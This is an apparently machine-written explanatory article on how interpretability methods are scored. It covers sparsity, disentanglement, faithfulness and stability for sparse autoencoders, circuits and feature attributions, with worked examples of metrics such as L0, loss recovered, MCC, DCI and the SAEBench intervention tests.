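# Measuring interpretability with several scores at once: sparsity, disentanglement, faithfulness and stability

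## The four properties and the explanations they are measured on

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A network has millions or billions of numerical weights, which training automatically adjusts until the outputs are good, and nobody can read a rule directly from the weights. Researchers have therefore developed methods that return something a person can inspect, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered or a map of the internal parts involved. Here, an explanation means anything such a method returns.

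An explanation can be wrong, or correct but useless. Researchers commonly judge explanations by their sparsity, disentanglement, faithfulness and stability. A sparse explanation uses few parts, and a disentangled one gives separate concepts separate parts. A faithful explanation matches what the network computes. A stable one changes little when the input, the data or the training run changes slightly.

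### The kinds of explanation

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called the activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the activation has 2,304 entries for each word or piece of a word. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as a review being positive. An entry rarely corresponds to a single concept, and most entries respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than its activation has entries. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the entries, and only a few directions are in use at any moment.

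Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, to recover those directions. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the few directions whose numbers are not zero. Each place in the list is a latent, which has a fixed direction and a value that changes with the input. The full set of directions is a feature dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, 32 for each entry of the activation, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Early dictionaries for small models contained latents for DNA sequences and legal language.

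A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. A well-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer a final group of heads away from the repeated name, and that group copies the other name.

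A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for its share in one prediction. A feature here is a piece of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a line on a form, not a direction in a feature dictionary. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the attribution might put 0.6 on missed payments, 0.3 on existing debt and 0.1 on a short credit history. US law requires the bank to give the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to pick those reasons with an attribution method.

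In a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is part of the model, which first predicts named concepts from the input and then computes its output from those predictions alone. For example, a model for medical images could rate how rugged, irregular and elongated a patch of tissue is, and then predict from the three ratings whether the patch is cancerous. According to *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), doctors look at such qualities first, so the qualities are natural units for an explanation.

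### The four properties in words

Sparsity matters because people can take in only so much. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define sparsity by the mental effort an explanation demands of its reader, then find that the published formulas all measure some form of size. Size is an imperfect measure of effort, since three obscure parts can be harder to understand than ten familiar ones. Too much sparsity also leaves out factors that mattered, according to *ExplainBench* (2025), a framework for comparing explanations of single predictions.

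Disentanglement is the degree to which different parts of a representation carry different concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a language model's knowledge of Paris. If the dictionary is well disentangled, a researcher can alter the latents for country so that the model places Paris in Japan, and the model will still answer that people there speak French. Disentanglement differs from concept completeness, which is the degree to which a single latent carries a whole concept. If forty latents respond only to countries, a researcher can easily separate countries from languages, but she has to find all forty before she can remove the concept of country.

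Faithfulness is different from plausibility. An explanation that attributes a loan refusal to missed payments may satisfy both the applicant and the loan officer even if the model relied on the postcode. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a developer who uses an unfaithful explanation to find out why a model went wrong will correct the wrong thing.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that shouldn't matter changes slightly. Published work disagrees about what that something is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the explanations for neighbouring inputs. In the documentation for the Interpreto software library, *Concept Explanation Metrics*, a dictionary is stable if it comes out the same from a different split of the data or a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025)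 uses random splits of the data and added noise. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) cover noise in the input, retraining and gradual shifts in the data. They also cover duplicate features, since an explanation shouldn't change just because the model receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of stability is incomplete unless it specifies what changed. For example, near-identical loan applications may get near-identical attributions, but those attributions may change considerably after the bank retrains its model.

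Papers use different names for the same properties, and *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) collects them. Stability under changes of input is also called "continuity" or "reliability", and its absence is called "sensitivity", but "sensitivity-n" is a name for a kind of faithfulness.

### Where the requirements came from

Sparsity came to interpretability from dictionary learning, which represents each signal as a sum of a few elements from a large set. Disentanglement came from representation learning, the study of how networks encode data. Researchers in that field often generate data from factors they control, such as the colour and position of an object in a picture, and check whether each unit of the learned code changes with only one factor. The scores from that work are still used, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tests how reliable they are.

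Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued early on that explanations should be explicit (immediately understandable), faithful and stable all at once, and they showed that popular methods fell short. In one test they added faint noise to the image of a handwritten digit. The model's confidence moved by at most 0.0001, yet the explanations changed considerably. They proposed a "self-explaining" network, which extracts a small number of concepts from the input, weights them and combines them into a prediction. A penalty during training discourages weights that change quickly between neighbouring inputs.

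They also said the concepts should be few, should not overlap and should preserve the relevant information in the input. Their 2018 paper thus covers all four properties, though it gives numerical scores only for faithfulness and stability. They relied on a sparsity penalty to prevent overlap. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but later work on feature dictionaries has found cases where encouraging sparsity makes concepts less separate.

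Later work used other combinations of properties. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, trained a network with one penalty on the number of input features it uses for each patient and another on differences between the features it selects for similar patients. Wang and colleagues required their circuit to be faithful, to contain everything the network uses for the task, and to contain nothing else. Subhash and colleagues sorted the formulas they collected into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people), but did not include disentanglement. SAEBench scores disentanglement but not stability.

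### Why one score is not enough

Each property, pursued alone, has a perfect solution that is worthless.

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still tell an applicant nothing. For example, a method could give each of the ten entries on every loan form a share of one tenth, regardless of the model or the applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that rankings of strongly correlated features cannot have every desirable property at once, and notes that equal shares escape the proof only because they make no attempt at faithfulness. Adding a second score does not necessarily solve this problem. A method that always puts all the weight on income is perfectly stable and as sparse as an attribution can be, but it is wrong about every model that uses anything else.

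For circuits, the trivial solution is the whole network. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, and their 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's performance. The full model, treated as its own circuit, has a gap of zero by definition but explains nothing. They therefore also checked that every component made some difference to the task.

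A small, faithful circuit can still be misleading. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks in equal parts, simple addition and remembering which object is in which box, and ran a standard search for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had 5% of the model's connections. On a faithfulness scale where 1 means performance equal to the full model's, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks do not share one mechanism. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The search had combined two mechanisms in one circuit, which could not be detected from the faithfulness score.

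A degenerate dictionary can score well on both sparsity and faithfulness without being disentangled. Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE with unlimited latents, exactly one of which is active on each input. It can have a separate latent for every activation that ever occurs, with that activation as the latent's direction, so it reconstructs each activation perfectly with the fewest possible active latents. But this dictionary is a lookup table. Each latent combines everything about its one input, which is the opposite of disentanglement, and no latent represents what two inputs have in common.

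A milder form of the problem persists in real dictionaries, which are finite. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, with an explained variance of about 0.71 (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average), but one design recovered 43% of the true directions while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Someone comparing the four by reconstruction at this level of sparsity would have had no reason to prefer the best one. The experiment assumes the superposition hypothesis, which the artificial data follow exactly, but this should have made the task easier for an SAE.

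A dictionary can also separate concepts well without being faithful to the network. A dictionary with two latents, one active only on French text and the other only on DNA sequences, would be perfectly disentangled, but an activation rebuilt from those two directions would lose nearly everything the network needs to continue an ordinary English sentence. Larger dictionaries can fail less obviously. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a dictionary may look sparse and meaningful even though its latents play no part in producing the behaviour under study.

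### One word, several scores

The four properties apply to every kind of explanation, but what researchers measure under each name changes with the kind.

| Property | Feature dictionary | Circuit | Feature attribution | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | latents active on one input | components or connections kept for the task | input features with a non-zero share | concepts behind one prediction |
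| Disentanglement | whether each latent carries one concept | whether the circuit holds one mechanism | seldom in question, since the parts are the input features themselves | whether each concept prediction tracks only its own concept |
| Faithfulness | how well the activation, or the model's output, survives rebuilding | how well the task survives with everything else switched off | how well the shares match the effect of removing features | built in for the step from concepts to output |
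| Stability | whether another training run yields the same directions | whether other data for the same task yield the same parts | whether near-identical inputs get similar shares | whether near-identical inputs get similar concept predictions |

Even the number of parts can't be compared directly between a circuit and a dictionary. The GPT-2 circuit uses the same 26 heads for a whole task, while a dictionary with 80 active latents draws a different 80 from tens of thousands on each input.

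The differences are larger for faithfulness. A score of 0.9 for a circuit usually means that, with the rest of the network switched off, the circuit recovers 90% of the performance gap between a baseline with everything off and the full model. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a circuit can do worse than the baseline or better than the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for the circuit behind one type of ambiguous sentence and 3.48 for another. The 3.48 is a poor result because a perfect match with the full model would score 1.

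For an attribution, a faithfulness score of 0.9 might be a correlation rather than a fraction of the model's performance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed input features, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell each time, and correlated these drops with the features' shares in the attribution. A correlation of 0.9 means that removing a feature with a larger share usually lowers the probability more.

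Two other common tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, apply to explanations that pick out a few words of a text. Sufficiency measures how much probability the predicted class loses when only the chosen words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures the loss when they are deleted. A loss of 0.9 is excellent for comprehensiveness, because the prediction depended on those words, but very poor for sufficiency, because the words could not support the prediction by themselves. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so reversing the sign of one test does not make them agree.

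Staying within one kind of explanation is not enough either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size for the same task and found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new data. How often this happened depended on the intervention used to compute the score.

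## Sparsity against faithfulness in feature dictionaries

Sparsity and faithfulness compete in a feature dictionary because an SAE's training objective contains a term for each. Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually support it with a plot of one against the other. The usefulness of such a plot depends on how both axes are computed, and researchers use several definitions for each.

### From activation to reconstruction

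The first half of an SAE, the encoder, multiplies the activation x by a matrix E of learned weights, adds a list of learned offsets b and replaces every negative result with zero. This last operation is known as ReLU:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

The entries of h are the values of the latents. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = Dh + c

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, c is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

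Training adjusts E, D, b and c over millions of activations to make a loss as small as possible. Karvonen and colleagues give the standard loss as:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the activation and those of its reconstruction. The second term is a number λ, chosen by the researcher, times the L1 norm of h, which is the sum of the latents' values. The columns of D keep a fixed length during training, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents' values tiny and the columns very long.

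If an activation is (3, 1) and two latents have directions along its two entries, activating them at 3 and 1 reconstructs it perfectly, with an L1 norm of 4. Dropping the second latent raises the squared error to 1 and lowers the L1 norm to 3. The training loss is the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. When λ is 0.5, the loss is 2 with both latents and 2.5 with only the first, so training favours keeping both. When λ is 2, the losses are 8 and 7, so training favours dropping the second.

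In the same example, with λ at 2, lowering the remaining latent from 3 to 2 adds 1 to the squared error but takes 2 off the penalty, so the total falls to 6. The L1 penalty therefore not only makes latents activate less often but also makes their activations too small, an effect known as activation shrinkage.

Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Newer designs work around this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the count in advance. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average count over a batch of inputs. A JumpReLU SAE sets each latent to zero below a learned threshold, and uses approximate gradients to train the thresholds against a penalty on the count.

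### L0 and variance explained

The usual sparsity score is L0, the average number of latents active per input, so lower means sparser. However, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses "L0" for the share of latents that are zero, so in its tables higher means sparser.

The simplest fidelity score is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and between layers, so researchers usually divide it by the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

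variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction of variance explained gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens (words or pieces of words), often the first token of a text. In the middle layers of these models, a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The paper's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Both figures hold because the variance outside that direction is only about 1/890 of the total, and a third of 1/890 is about 0.04%.

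The problem also affects dictionaries that other researchers use. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the unexplained share overall. For Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, it was 98.8 times. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that extremely large activations were removed from the training data but gives no cutoff. When Delisle and Tan also removed such activations, about 0.8% of the total, from the test data, the ratio for Qwen-Scope fell to about 1.03. A variance-explained figure therefore means little unless the paper also states which tokens it covers.

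The weighting can even reverse a ranking. Delisle and Tan trained one SAE on whitened activations, which they had rescaled to even out the variance across directions. Its error outside the dominant direction was 39.4% lower than a standard SAE's, but its total error was 2.4 times as high, so the standard SAE scores better on variance explained. That ranking has some justification, because language models use the massive values to direct attention and can break down without them. A better solution is to copy the dominant direction across unchanged and train the SAE on what remains. Compared with the standard SAE, this lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 37.6% and also lowered the total error.

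### Loss recovered and its baseline

Variance explained measures how much of the activation survives, not whether the model can still use it. To test that, researchers run the model, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The score is called loss recovered:

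(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when the activation is replaced with something uninformative, usually all zeros (zero-ablation). With zero-ablation, a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.2, and zero-ablation raises the loss to 10. Loss recovered is (2.2 − 10) / (2.0 − 10), or 0.975. Mean-ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many texts, might raise the loss only to 4, because the average resembles a real activation more than zeros do. Loss recovered is then (2.2 − 4) / (2.0 − 4), or 0.90. The SAE raises the loss by 0.2 in both cases, but the shortfall from a perfect score grows from 2.5% to 10% because the baseline changed.

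Both baselines are in use, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the resulting scores as not comparable. Zero-ablation gives the higher score in this example. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that setting a language model's main activations to zero does so much harm that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. Its dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with the dictionary in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Reporting the rise in loss itself (0.2 in the invented example) avoids choosing a baseline, but readers then need to know how much that rise matters for the model.

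A good faithfulness score doesn't prove that training found meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values, and the model's loss was only modestly worse than with fully trained SAEs. When they let the directions move slightly from their random starting points, the results were close to those of fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes better.

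### The sparsity-fidelity curve

A trained SAE has one L0 and one fidelity score, so it is a single point on a plot of fidelity against L0. To get a curve, researchers train several SAEs of the same design on the same layer, each with a different λ or k, and join the points. Fidelity usually rises with L0 because more active directions capture more of the activation.

One design has a better trade-off than another if it reconstructs better at every L0, which also means it needs fewer active latents to reach the same fidelity. If each design reconstructs better at some L0 values, neither is better overall, and the choice depends on how many latents a researcher is willing to read per input. Karvonen and colleagues advise training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way, because many other SAE scores also change with sparsity. If a comparison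 uses only one SAE per design, a difference in L0 may be mistaken for a better method.

Zaigrajew and colleagues drew such curves for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. They compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with a Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild each activation several times over, first from a few latents and then from more and more. The two Matryoshka versions differ in how much weight training gives to the sparser reconstructions. These are their results on images for dictionaries of 6,144 latents:

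| SAE | Latents at zero | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on sparse reconstructions | 82.9% | 0.7% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% |

The equal-weights Matryoshka SAE is sparser than both ReLU SAEs, and its error is no higher than theirs. TopK with k = 256 is sparser than either Matryoshka version but reconstructs worse, so none of these three is better than another on both scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues claim a better Pareto frontier for their design. The more relevant evidence is a second experiment, in which they trained Matryoshka SAEs at only two levels, 128 and 256 latents, and reported an improvement over TopK at matching levels.

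The curve also leaves out resources other than active latents, such as storage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricts each latent's direction to a small, fixed selection of the activation's entries. The SAE's fidelity gets closer to that of an ordinary one as each direction is allowed more entries. The restricted versions have far fewer weights to store, which may justify their slightly lower fidelity, but the curve shows only the lower fidelity.

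In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a release from Alibaba, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are trained to follow users' requests. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, they trained SAEs at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the other main component of a layer) and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They made dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents with target L0 values of 80 and 160, and set aside a billion tokens of text for evaluation. They report variance explained and the rise in the model's loss.

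Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. A researcher who looked only at variance explained would conclude that the extra 80 active latents were wasted. Reconstructions of the attention output hurt the model more than reconstructions of the residual stream or the MLP output. For the residual stream and the MLP output, the SAEs preserved performance well in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few and gradually improved again in later layers.

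Two L0 values per dictionary size give only two points on the curve, too few to show where the benefit of more active latents starts to level off. Qwen-Scope also offers two values, 50 and 100. For its two mixture-of-experts models, the SAEs with an L0 of 50 have 32,000 latents and those with an L0 of 100 have 128,000, so any difference between them could come from sparsity or dictionary size. Releases probably offer so few points because training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute.

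### What the curve cannot tell

Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. It may not even be necessary, because a correct dictionary can score lower on it than an incorrect one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and compared two dictionaries at an L0 of 5. One contained the 50 true directions. The other was an SAE trained at that L0, whose latents blended directions that tended to occur together. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the blended one. When only five latents can be active to represent eleven directions, a latent that covers parts of several directions reduces the error more than one that covers a single direction exactly. They also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary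 is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there. The wrong dictionary has the advantage only when L0 is below the true value. That value is unknown for a real language model, so a plot of reconstruction error against L0 is not enough to tell where the comparison is reliable.

Two dictionaries can also share the same point on the plot but preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for linear readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, fitted to predict some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. The proof uses ridge regression, which fits the weights w to targets y by minimising the average squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖². (This λ is different from the one in the SAE's loss.) The distortion of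 a readout is the squared difference between predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructions, with the weights fitted separately to each.

Proposition 1 states that for every λ above zero there are two reconstructions of the same activations with equal squared error, equal L0 and equal total distortion over a full set of independent targets, yet each preserves some readout better than the other does. The construction needs only two inputs and two entries. The original activations are (a, 0) and (0, a), and the dictionary has one latent along each entry. Reconstruction A makes the first activation too large by δ, and reconstruction B does the same to the second. Each input uses one latent, so L0 is 1 in both cases, and both squared errors are δ². In this arrangement, the ridge prediction for an input with activation size t and target 1 is t²/(t² + 2λ). With a =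 1, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the numbers are:

| | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the first input | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activation of the second input | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction for the first input, when only it has target 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Prediction for the second input, when only it has target 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

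If a researcher wants to know whether an input is the first one, reconstruction B doesn't change the readout, while A distorts it by 0.19² ≈ 0.037. The results for A and B swap when the target is the second input, so their average distortions are equal and averaging doesn't help choose between them.

The example is deliberately small, and its effect is mild. Neither reconstruction destroys any information. Distortion here means departure from the prediction the original activations would have given, not loss of accuracy, and the "distorted" prediction of 0.69 is closer to the target of 1 than the original 0.50. The distortion also depends on the ridge penalty. As λ approaches zero, all the predictions in the table approach 1 and the difference disappears. The proposition establishes that error and L0 do not determine which readouts are preserved, but not that the difference is large in practice.

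A result from Deshpande gives reason to expect a larger difference in real dictionaries. It calculates the penalty for leaving out a direction entirely, in a simplified setting that limits the number of directions but does not require sparsity. Under squared error, the penalty is s, the direction's total squared size over the data. Under readout distortion, it is (s/(s + nλ))², where n is the number of inputs, and never exceeds 1. If nλ is 1, the penalty for omitting a direction with s = 100 is 25 times that for one with s = 4 under squared error, but only about 1.5 times under readout distortion. Training an SAE on squared error therefore does little to preserve a weak direction, even if a readout could use that direction almost as well as a strong one.

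To test the effect in trained SAEs, Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. One SAE in each pair used the usual loss, and the other added readout distortion to it. Both started from the same random weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. Squared error differed by at most 0.31% within a pair, and all L0 values were between 30.5 and 31.3. On new data, the modified SAEs had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion, measured with targets that treated all inputs alike and did not represent any particular concept. The modified SAE did clearly better on 67% to 69% of random targets and the ordinary one on 9% to 10%, with no clear difference on the rest. Three pairs on one layer of a small, old model are weak evidence for how large the effect is elsewhere, but they do show that it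 occurs outside the two-input example.

Deshpande also put the reconstructions back into GPT-2. On ordinary web text, the modified SAEs disturbed the model's predicted probabilities 1% to 3% less than the ordinary ones. On 2,048 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, which GPT-2 without an SAE gets right 99.7% of the time, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the modified SAEs in all three pairs. Loss recovered is usually averaged over ordinary text, so it can miss a decline confined to one narrow task.

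## How disentanglement is scored, by correlation and by intervention

Researchers can compute a dictionary's L0 and reconstruction error from activations alone. To score disentanglement, they also need labels, because someone has to decide which concepts should be separate. With texts labelled for sentiment and tense, for example, they can measure which latents correlate with which labels. They can also intervene by changing a latent's value and checking which concepts change in the model. Correlation and intervention scores for the same dictionary can differ greatly.

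### Scores from correlation

The simplest correlational score is concept MCC, short for mean correlation coefficient. For each labelled concept, the researcher finds the latent that correlates with it most strongly, and then averages these best correlations:

concept MCC = (1/d) Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(hᵢ, zⱼ)|

Here hᵢ is the value of latent i, zⱼ is the label for concept j, and d is the number of concepts. A score of 1 means that every concept has a latent that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, pick the best latent for each concept separately, as in this formula. *Who Guards the Guardians?* uses a stricter version in which each latent can be matched to only one concept. Its review of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors from data found that 25 used MCC, far more than any other standard score.

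A low concept MCC is ambiguous because the concept may be missing from the dictionary or spread over several latents. A middling score is also ambiguous, because a latent that adds two uncorrelated concepts of equal variance correlates at 0.71 with each.

The mutual information gap (MIG) is aimed at concepts spread over several latents. Mutual information measures how much a latent's value reduces the uncertainty about a concept. For each concept, the researcher takes the highest mutual information that any latent reaches, I₁, and the second highest, I₂. She usually divides the gap by the concept's entropy H, the most information any latent could carry about it, and averages over concepts:

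MIG for concept j = (I₁ − I₂) / H(zⱼ)

If two latents carry the concept equally well, the mutual information gap (MIG) is zero. MIG does not check whether the best latent also carries other concepts. It is poorly calibrated too, and in simulations for *Who Guards the Guardians?* it stayed below 1 even when each latent was a rescaled copy of one independent factor.

DCI-ES keeps these failures apart by giving several scores. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness, informativeness, explicitness and size; Mueller and colleagues use the first four.) The researcher trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the latents and records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of latent i for predicting concept j. Disentanglement depends on how one latent's importance divides among the concepts. With pᵢⱼ as concept j's share of latent i's total importance, the score for the latent is:

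Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ (logarithm to base d, the number of concepts)

Concept completeness depends on how one concept's importance divides among the latents. With qᵢⱼ as latent i's share of the total importance for concept j, the score for the concept is:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ (logarithm to base m, the number of latents)

The overall scores are averages weighted by importance, so latents that help predict nothing have no influence.

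If a dictionary has 16 latents and one concept is spread evenly over four of them, which track nothing else, those four latents each have a disentanglement of 1. The concept's completeness is only 1 + log₁₆ ¼, or 0.5, because each latent holds a quarter of it. A latent with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for two concepts has a disentanglement of 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.53, which is low for a latent that mostly tracks one concept.

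Both scores are hard to compare between studies because their logarithm bases depend on the dictionary size and the number of labelled concepts. If the same four latents belonged to a dictionary of 65,536, concept completeness would be 0.875 instead of 0.5, although the concept would be just as fragmented. Labelling two more concepts unrelated to the 0.9-and-0.1 latent would raise that latent's disentanglement from 0.53 to 0.77.

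Informativeness is how accurately a classifier predicts the concept from all the latents together, or 1 minus its normalised error. Explicitness measures how simple that classifier can be. To compute it, researchers train classifiers of increasing capacity, plot their error against capacity, and subtract the normalised area under the curve from 1. The score is highest when the simplest classifier does as well as any other.

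### Where the correlational scores go wrong

*Who Guards the Guardians?* tests these scores on representations built by formula from known factors. This involves no training, so a wrong score must come from the metric or from too few samples.

Correlated concepts inflate MCC. Two latents that both equal the sum of two concepts do not separate those concepts. When each concept has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is ρ, each latent's correlation with either concept is √((1 + ρ)/2). The score is therefore 0.71 for uncorrelated concepts but 0.97, close to perfect, when ρ is 0.9, even though the latents separate the concepts no better.

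The disentanglement score can also be too low. The resistance of a wire depends on its temperature, so a latent that tracks only temperature also predicts resistance. A sufficiently flexible classifier assigns that latent importance for both, so a perfectly disentangled representation scores below 1.

Chance also inflates MCC, because the score picks the best of many latents. Among m latents of pure noise tested on n labelled samples, the highest correlation with a given concept is around √(2 ln m / n). In one simulation with as many latents as concepts and two samples per latent, noise scored 0.83. The paper advises against trusting MCC when the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. That rule comes from simulations with at most 200 latents, and it seems too strict for large dictionaries. With 4,096 latents, the formula gives a chance level of 0.24 for 300 samples but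 only 0.02 for 40,960, the fewest samples the rule allows. A safer approach, which the paper also recommends, is to compute the score for random latents with the same numbers of latents, samples and concepts, and report both results.

Another problem is that extra latents can inflate the disentanglement score. When every latent mixed all five factors, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though it should have stayed low. SAEs have thousands of latents for each labelled concept, so a high score for an SAE should be compared with the score of another representation that also has many more entries than concepts.

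Disentanglement and concept completeness can both approach 1 even when a representation has lost most of the factors. No latent predicts the missing factors, so they get no weight in the averages. Only informativeness falls, which is a good reason to always report it with disentanglement.

### Scores from intervention

Even a correct correlational score shows only what a latent's value predicts. Researchers intervene on the latent to find out what else changes when it changes. Karvonen and colleagues include three such tests in SAEBench. They took RAVEL from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) and introduced spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one concept from an activation.

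| Score | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | prompts about two entities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and one attribute to change, such as the country | copy selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, rebuild the activation and let the model complete the prompt | the average of cause (success in changing the chosen attribute) and isolation (success in leaving the other attributes alone) |
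| SCR | a probe for profession that has also learned to rely on gender | set the few latents most closely tied to gender to zero | the improvement in the probe's accuracy on profession |
| TPP | one yes-or-no probe for each of several classes | set the few latents most relevant to one class to zero | how much accuracy falls for that class compared with the others |

RAVEL scores depend on how the latents are chosen. The original test used a linear probe to choose them. Karvonen and colleagues instead train a mask that decides whether to copy each latent. They train it on 7,000 examples, half of which reward changing the target attribute and half of which reward preserving the others, then test it on 3,000 new examples about cities and Nobel laureates. The mask can select any number of latents, so a dictionary can score well even if it spreads the concept of country over forty of them. RAVEL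 therefore tests disentanglement but not concept completeness.

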